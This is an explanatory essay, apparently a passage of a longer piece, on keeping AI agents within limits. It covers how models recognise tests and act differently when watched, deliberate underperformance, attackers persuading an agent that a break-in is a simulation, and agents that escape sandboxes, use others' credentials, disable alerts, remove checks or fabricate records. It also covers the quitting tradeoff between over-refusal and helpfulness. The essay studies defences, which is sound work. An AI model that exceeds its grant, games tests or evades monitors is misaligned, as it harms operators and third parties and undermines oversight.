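In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, the model's reasoning stated that it was being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. But recognising a test does not seem to cause the performance gap on its own, because performance did not change significantly when Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were in an evaluation.

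How the model interpreted the purpose of the test mattered more. When it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, according to Infobae. When it interpreted the test as being about resisting prompt injection, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

The low figure may arise because agents mistake real warnings for prompt injections. Both are text in a tool's output, from someone other than the user, that tells the agent to stop what it is doing. An agent that suspects an injection should ignore the text and continue with the user's task, which is the wrong response to a real warning. Several defences against prompt injection train models to ignore instructions in the material they read. If such training makes an agent suspicious of every instruction in its tool outputs, it could make the agent more likely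 to ignore real warnings. Hsu and Arnesen's results are consistent with this, although they do not show that such training caused the low scores.

A model's guesses can change its score even if its response to each kind of situation stays the same. Let $q_o$ be the share of runs in which the model believes that the test has objective $o$, and $s_o$ its success rate in those runs. Its test score is then

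$$s_{\text{test}}=\sum_o q_o\,s_o$$

If only the two objectives above occurred, with success rates of 61.3% and 22.8%, a model that guessed correctly in 80% of runs would score 53.6%, and one that guessed correctly in 40% would score 38.2%. The 15-point difference would reflect only how often each model guessed correctly.

Clearer warnings might both help the model guess the test's purpose and make it more likely to stop, so the success rates alone do not prove that the guess changes the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen therefore told models what the test was for, sometimes incorrectly. Success rose substantially when the stated purpose was correct and fell when it was incorrect. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose affect the score, though it does not show that they account for the entire gap between tests and use.

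The gap itself is less certain, because the test situations only roughly matched the real ones. If the real warnings were plainer or easier to obey, the models would have done better in use for that reason alone. The sample of six models is also small. The counts of how often a model recognised a test rely on its written reasoning, so they miss any recognition it didn't write down.

### Why a gap in either direction matters

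If the server agent stops at 46% of warnings in a test and at 70% in use, the test gives a cautious estimate. However, the direction of this gap depends on what the model believes, and a change in the test's wording could reverse it.

The gap also makes progress hard to measure. In the example with two objectives, a developer could raise the score from 46.1% to 61.3% by making the purpose of the test obvious. The agent would behave no better on real servers, where its reasoning rarely concerns tests. Several rounds of adversarial training might unintentionally have the same effect, because they expose the model to many examples of the kind of situation its developer uses for testing.

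Poor test results can lead to the wrong fix as well. Suppose an agent obeys nearly all real warnings but fails half of its tests because it mistakes the test warnings for prompt injections. Its developer might respond by training it to obey any notice it finds in a tool's output. The test score would rise, but an attacker could then stop the agent, or perhaps redirect it, with a forged notice.

A gap in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the server agent always stops at a warning when it suspects a test, and stops at 90% of warnings otherwise. If it suspects a test in 99% of test runs and 5% of real tasks, it will fail to stop at 0.1% of warnings in tests and 9.5% in use. Running more tests would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but not bring it closer to 9.5%.

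In 2025, OpenAI worked with the testing organisation Apollo Research to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training lowered the rate from 13% to 0.4% in its o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But rare serious failures remained, and the company warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. Some of the roughly thirtyfold reduction could therefore be limited to behaviour during tests. In a later post on models' awareness of their situation, OpenAI stated more definitely that awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

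A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers this possibility, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because current methods of measuring such recognition are imperfect.

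People can also exploit a model's beliefs about whether it is being tested. According to Mediasat, hackers in August 2026 convinced the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, that a break-in was only a simulation, and used it to attack seven companies. If an agent's learned limits weaken when it thinks nothing is real, an attacker can weaken them by convincing it that the attack is a simulation.

### Making tests harder to recognise

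Models have been good at spotting tests for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study of 1,000 records of model activity, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. The models also suspected tests too often, so an agent may sometimes mistake a real warning for part of a test.

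Models find it harder to tell tests from real use when the tests are built from real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that when researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9% to 100% of the time. In the deployment simulations of Williams and colleagues, models judged that they were being evaluated about as often as they did in real use. This removes one source of error from forecasts based on such simulations, at least for ordinary conversations.

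Agents are harder to test because another model has to invent what their tools return. OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) warns that inconsistencies in these invented results can reveal that a task is artificial, even when it came from a real user. More capable models notice such inconsistencies more easily, so an environment that seemed real to one generation may not seem real to the next. Citing OpenAI's system card, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

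OpenAI notes that the models which did better on the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help to rank them even though its percentages were wrong. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI also says it built tests from failures it had seen in its own use of a new model, and that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour after the model went back into use. This is the best evidence here that training against known failures can help outside the test, but it is the developer's own account. The company also rebuilt other safeguards at the same time, including its monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

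### Three ways of measuring alignment

The December post says that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and describes three partial substitutes. The first is a fixed set of tests for known problems. For GPT-6.2, these included tests of whether agents get around explicit denials, take destructive actions or exceed their permissions. Such tests can show whether a known failure has returned, which matters because robustness can fall between versions.

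The second is to watch models during training and in use. This requires no artificial situation, but monitors may miss misbehaviour, and rare failures take a long time to appear. Safeguards also hide what would have happened without them. If an outside control blocks every attempt by the server agent to delete live files, the operator can't tell from the undamaged files whether the agent's own habit of stopping would have been enough to protect them. The operator would need a record of the blocked attempts.

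For the third, OpenAI gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These auditors can change the task, its wording and its environment, watch how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. OpenAI reports that it found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a closed environment to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

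In each of these cases the model was apparently trying to finish its work. No user had asked for anything forbidden, so training a model to refuse harmful requests might not have helped. The company also describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications too, so it disabled security alerts. A developer probably wouldn't include that exact misunderstanding in a list of attacks.

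OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests to compare models and try remedies. These tests cover only what the auditors found, and later models may learn to recognise them. Like other failures found by attackers, the findings do not show how often a model fails. OpenAI combines the three kinds of evidence because each can catch some failures that the others miss. All three would miss a rare failure that no auditor has triggered and no monitor can recognise.

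### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The server agent would fail in a similar way if it went beyond the machines or actions its operator had approved.

The case shows that a leading developer could not rely on a learned limit in one of its most advanced models, even though it had a strong incentive to release a finished product. It also shows that test results can change a developer's decision.

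The case does not show how often the model would have exceeded its scope in real use. Hsu and Arnesen found that models ignored warnings more often in tests, and something similar could have happened here. The case also does not show that adversarial training was at fault. The failures might have involved situations that the training never covered, or training for other abilities might have weakened a limit that had held before. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to examine the training history and test earlier versions of the model on the same tasks.

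Models that did reach the public may also have this fault. OpenAI may have tested GPT-6.1 Astra more thoroughly than other developers test their models, and a company that tests less carefully will find fewer problems to report. Shelving the model was still reasonable. If the tests exaggerated the problem, OpenAI lost some time and revenue, but if they were accurate, releasing the model would have left customers running agents that ignored the limits set for them.

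## Stops the model chooses compared with stops imposed on it

An operator who cannot count on an agent's trained limits can have the surrounding software, or harness, stop it instead. Munirathinam compared the two approaches in June 2026. Six models each worked on a task with simulated tools until a halt notice arrived, marked by a line in a fixed format. In 20 trials per model, the harness searched every tool result for that line and ended the run when it found it, so the model never got another turn. In another 20, the harness let the model decide whether to stop. Ten more trials per model contained no notice, to check for false alarms.

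The imposed stop worked in all 120 trials, and the harness never stopped a run by mistake in the 60 trials without a notice. Agents left to choose stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%). Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100. The agents that could choose took a total of 195 actions after the notice. Several of the models were small or old, so 23% is a poor estimate for the best current agents.

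The imposed stop worked in all 120 trials, but that result alone would still allow a failure rate of about 2.5%. The stronger evidence is the code, which a reviewer can read to confirm that the program cannot call the model again once the line appears. Munirathinam therefore describes the perfect score as true by construction. The false-alarm result does depend on the sample, and by the rule of three it allows a rate of up to 5%. An agent would probably also be stopped if it merely opened the documentation for the halt format or read a forged notice.

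Munirathinam also warns that the imposed stop is not a security barrier. It has no effect on an agent that works outside the controlled loop or never passes the relevant tool result through it. If the server agent had already started a separate deletion script, ending the agent's run would not necessarily stop the script.

Other experiments in the same study show that whether a model chooses to stop in one situation is a poor guide to whether it will in another. When a login notice asked automated visitors to leave, GPT-4o-mini left in 20 of 20 trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. When the request came in the middle of a task on a real server, GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 20 trials and Gemini in 16. A developer who tested only the login notice would have picked the model that never stopped mid-task. But the measure is strict, because an agent that ran two remaining harmless commands and then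 reported the halt counted as having failed to stop.

### Telling agents when to quit

An operator can also try to make an agent more likely to choose to stop by giving it clearer instructions. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 models in 144 risky scenarios, with a language model simulating the tools. The user's request was harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent has to realise that it does not know which Alice Smith the user means.

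The team compared three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second told the agent it could quit at any time, and the third, the strict set, told it to quit if it could not rule out harmful consequences or lacked the information to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about the test scenarios wrote the strict set. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table shows results for five of the models under the first set and the strict set.

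| Model | Safety, no mention | Safety, strict | Helpfulness, no mention | Helpfulness, strict | Tasks quit under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

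Across all 12 models, the strict instructions raised safety by an average of 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission to quit, without the strict conditions, raised safety by only 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act", which an agent overcomes only if its instructions state firmly when to stop.

The overall average understates the loss of helpfulness in the models that gained the most safety. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points of safety and lost about 0.10 of helpfulness. Most of the six open models rarely quit, and as a group they gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, which offset much of the proprietary models' loss in the average. Even so, the proprietary models lost little helpfulness compared with the safety they gained.

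The loss of helpfulness could be larger in ordinary work. Every scenario was designed to contain a hidden risk, so the test does not measure how often an agent under these instructions would abandon a clear and harmless task. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness partly because it had been doing them badly, scoring about 1 out of 3. The strict instructions also leave the model to decide whether to stop, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit, although it received the same instructions as the other models.

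### What an imposed stop depends on

An enforced interlock needs something to detect the dangerous condition before it can act. If a detector recognises a share $d$ of dangerous cases, and the stop then works in a share $s$ of those, the interlock blocks

$$P(\text{blocked}\mid\text{dangerous}) = d\,s$$

For Munirathinam's harness, $s$ is 1, and $d$ is also 1 if every warning uses the fixed format. But $d$ is 0 for a server that states in plain English that automated work must stop. If only a tenth of the servers used the format, the harness would catch a tenth of the warnings, even though it would end the run after every warning it caught.

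A permission check on file deletion depends on a condition that is easy to detect. Suppose the operator lets the server agent's account delete files only in the archive folders of 12 servers, and the agent tries to delete a customer database on one of them. The operating system compares the account, the action and the folder with its list, finds no matching permission and blocks the deletion. The agent's reasons are not part of the comparison, so no persuasive text can change the result. With 50 folders per server and three actions (reading, writing and deleting), there are 1,800 combinations, and a short program can try them all, which nobody can do for every possible warning.

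The check still depends on its list. If one of the servers goes into live use and nobody updates the list, the check will work as designed but apply a permission that is now wrong. An agent with permission to overwrite a file can destroy its contents without deleting it. An agent that finds another account's credentials can use that account's permissions, and OpenAI's auditors have caught models doing this. These weaknesses are serious, but an administrator can look for them in the system's settings.

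Dangerous intent is much harder for a classifier to detect. Suppose a chat service receives a million questions about chemicals, 100 of them from people who want to poison someone. The service blocks every question that its classifier scores above a threshold. If the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the service blocks 95 of the 100 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. A lower threshold might catch 99 dangerous questions but block 50,000 harmless ones. In both cases the blocking code works correctly, and every error comes from the classifier.

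The 95% also applies only to questions like those in the test, and adaptive attacks have found wordings that get past most of the detectors they were tried on. The developer can search for such wordings and retrain the classifier, but this is adversarial training of a different model, with the same limits.

### A fast stop and a slower detector

OpenAI's research systems combine trained detectors with an imposed stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The pause therefore doesn't require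 a confirmed problem, but it can happen only after a detector has raised an alert.

OpenAI had good reason to expand its monitoring. In July 2026, its agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A new incident in September provides better evidence, because the replay tested the system on a known failure. In September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes,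 and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

The stop is ordinary software. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service, announced in November 2026, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job has an identification number, and the program that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue before producing more output. If a monitor or a researcher has ended the job, the program produces no more output. OpenAI put the check in this program because many people write the code for individual research jobs and it changes often, while only a few central programs run the models. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier authorisations to handle the number of requests.

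If Control Room itself fails, the system refuses all requests. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that after a stop, the underlying job may keep running without further model output, so a program that an agent had already started could continue. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or figures for false alerts.

The 35 seconds also start only after the decision to intervene. Even if the reviewer had stopped the model immediately on opening the September alert, detection and waiting would have taken up to 18 minutes. Eliminating the 35-second delay, as OpenAI is trying to do, would therefore help much less than earlier detection, and it would not help at all with an action that no monitor flagged as dangerous.

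### Least privilege

Least privilege reduces the need to detect bad intentions by giving an agent only the access that its task requires. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* expresses this as a condition on each action $a$:

$$\mathrm{auth}(a)\subseteq A$$

Here $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority the action uses, and $A$ is the authority the user granted. If $A$ covers deletion in only one folder, the agent satisfies the condition when it deletes a file there with a tool limited to that folder, but not when it deletes the same file with a tool that can delete across the whole account. A test that records only whether the agent refused or complied would score both actions the same.

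The paper describes an attack in which retrieved text contains a request for an agent to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing a particular user. The original model refused. A version trained to resist prompt injections carried out such attacks 78% of the time, apparently because the requests lacked the words it had learned to associate with danger. Agents also exceed their authority when nobody attacks them. In another study cited in the paper, they kept to the least access necessary throughout on fewer than 15% of requests. One reason is that a broad tool often requires fewer details than a narrow one, since the agent doesn't have to name a folder or an account.

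The paper's remedy is a monitor outside the model that checks each proposed action against the grant. It can allow the action, narrow its scope or refer it to a person. If the server agent asked to clear an entire disk, for example, the monitor could restrict the command to the archive folder. This check would work the same way whether the agent had misunderstood its task, followed an injected instruction or deliberately ignored a warning.

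The paper also argues that training cannot teach this restraint, because the model's input does not contain the grant. This claim seems too strong, because a developer can describe the grant in the agent's instructions. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, training with a penalty for exceeding permissions increased the rate of safe task completion. An external check is still preferable when the grant is exact, because it does not depend on whether the model learned the rule.

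The grant is easy to write for an instruction like "delete archive files older than 30 days" but hard for one like "sort out the storage problem." *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* lists this difficulty among its open problems, along with how often such checks would block legitimate work and how a grant should pass to helper agents. A grant that is too narrow stops the agent from doing its job, and an operator who tires of the interruptions may replace it with one that is far too broad.

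### Interruptibility

Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a problem, while interruptibility concerns what people can do afterwards. An agent is interruptible if its operators can pause, redirect or stop it at any point and reverse its actions, and if it cannot interfere with their means of doing so. The controls must therefore sit outside the agent's reasoning and have privileges that the agent lacks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure and to override or reverse its output.

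Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so the operator also needs a way to reverse its actions. If the operator stops the server agent after it has deleted 400 of 1,000 files, those 400 are still gone. To make them recoverable, the operator can have the delete command move files to a holding folder for a week. The agent must not have permission to empty that folder, or the protection would again depend on the agent's behaviour.

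Stopping at the wrong moment can also cause harm, for example by leaving a database half updated. Operators may therefore want to try milder measures, such as slowing the agent down or cutting off one tool, before they end the run. A cooperative agent can help prevent such harm. Under Munirathinam's proposed standard, an agent that receives a halt notice would take only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state and then report what it has done. The harness that ended every run could not do this. If a short delay would not be dangerous, an operator could send the halt notice first and impose the stop a few seconds later if the agent continued.

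### Several layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment here means training the model to behave as intended, so the interlocks in that layer are learned. The sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach, is enforced. Monitoring relies partly on trained models.

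OpenAI relies on these layers to different degrees at different stages, and during research it mainly keeps models in sandboxes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy, says the company concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models. It then rebuilt its research systems with several barriers, including virtual machines and network boundaries, and gave frontier training no live internet access. The September escape came later and led OpenAI to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

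Enforced barriers can therefore have unknown gaps too, and developers look for them by attacking the barriers. OpenAI's guidelines for training recommend letting partly trained versions of new models attack the sandbox so that staff can close the gaps the models find. This search can also miss gaps, but the repairs are easier to check because an engineer who corrects a faulty network setting can see exactly what changed, unlike a developer who retrains a model.

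Several imperfect layers can protect much better than one if they fail in different circumstances. Suppose the server agent ignores one warning in 1,000 and a monitor misses one in 100 of the resulting deletions. If these failures are independent, the two layers together let through one dangerous deletion in 100,000 warnings. But if the agent ignores warnings because it mistakes them for prompt injections, and the monitor makes the same mistake, the combined rate could be close to one in 1,000. Shared mistakes are probably more common when both layers are language models trained on similar data. A permission check is less likely to share them because it does not interpret the warning.

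### Dangers that rules do not cover

The main argument for keeping learned interlocks is that nobody can write a rule for every danger. In the delivery example, the user has asked the agent to grant access and the agent has permission to do so, so every permission check would pass even if the agent chose the wrong Alice Smith. Only something that understands the request can notice the ambiguity. Similarly, the server agent may have permission to delete every file in an archive folder that contains the only record of a disputed payment. If a note in the folder mentions the dispute, a well-trained agent might read it and ask the operator before deleting anything.

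This problem grows as agents become more useful. Once OpenAI releases a model internally, staff can connect it to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems. IT之家 reports that the company then relies more on alignment, together with system-level protection and live monitoring. A sandbox strict enough to prevent most harm would also block most of that work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI calls alignment the first line of defence in its training guidelines. A model that does not look for ways around its restrictions is safer even if they have an undiscovered gap.

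OpenAI also doubts that its other safeguards can yet support the kind of assurance expected in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in these two industries. But OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. Fixed rules face the same difficulty, since the people who write them have to anticipate what the model might do.

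The argument is a good reason to train agents to recognise danger, and the quitting study shows that their judgement can catch some problems with actions their permissions allow. It is a weaker reason to let the agent decide whether to stop when software could force it to. A rule against deleting files on live servers has little downside if there is an up-to-date list of those servers, and the agent can still notice other dangers. There may be no such list for the disputed payment record. The operator can keep a backup, but otherwise has to rely on the agent's judgement without knowing which unforeseen dangers it will recognise.
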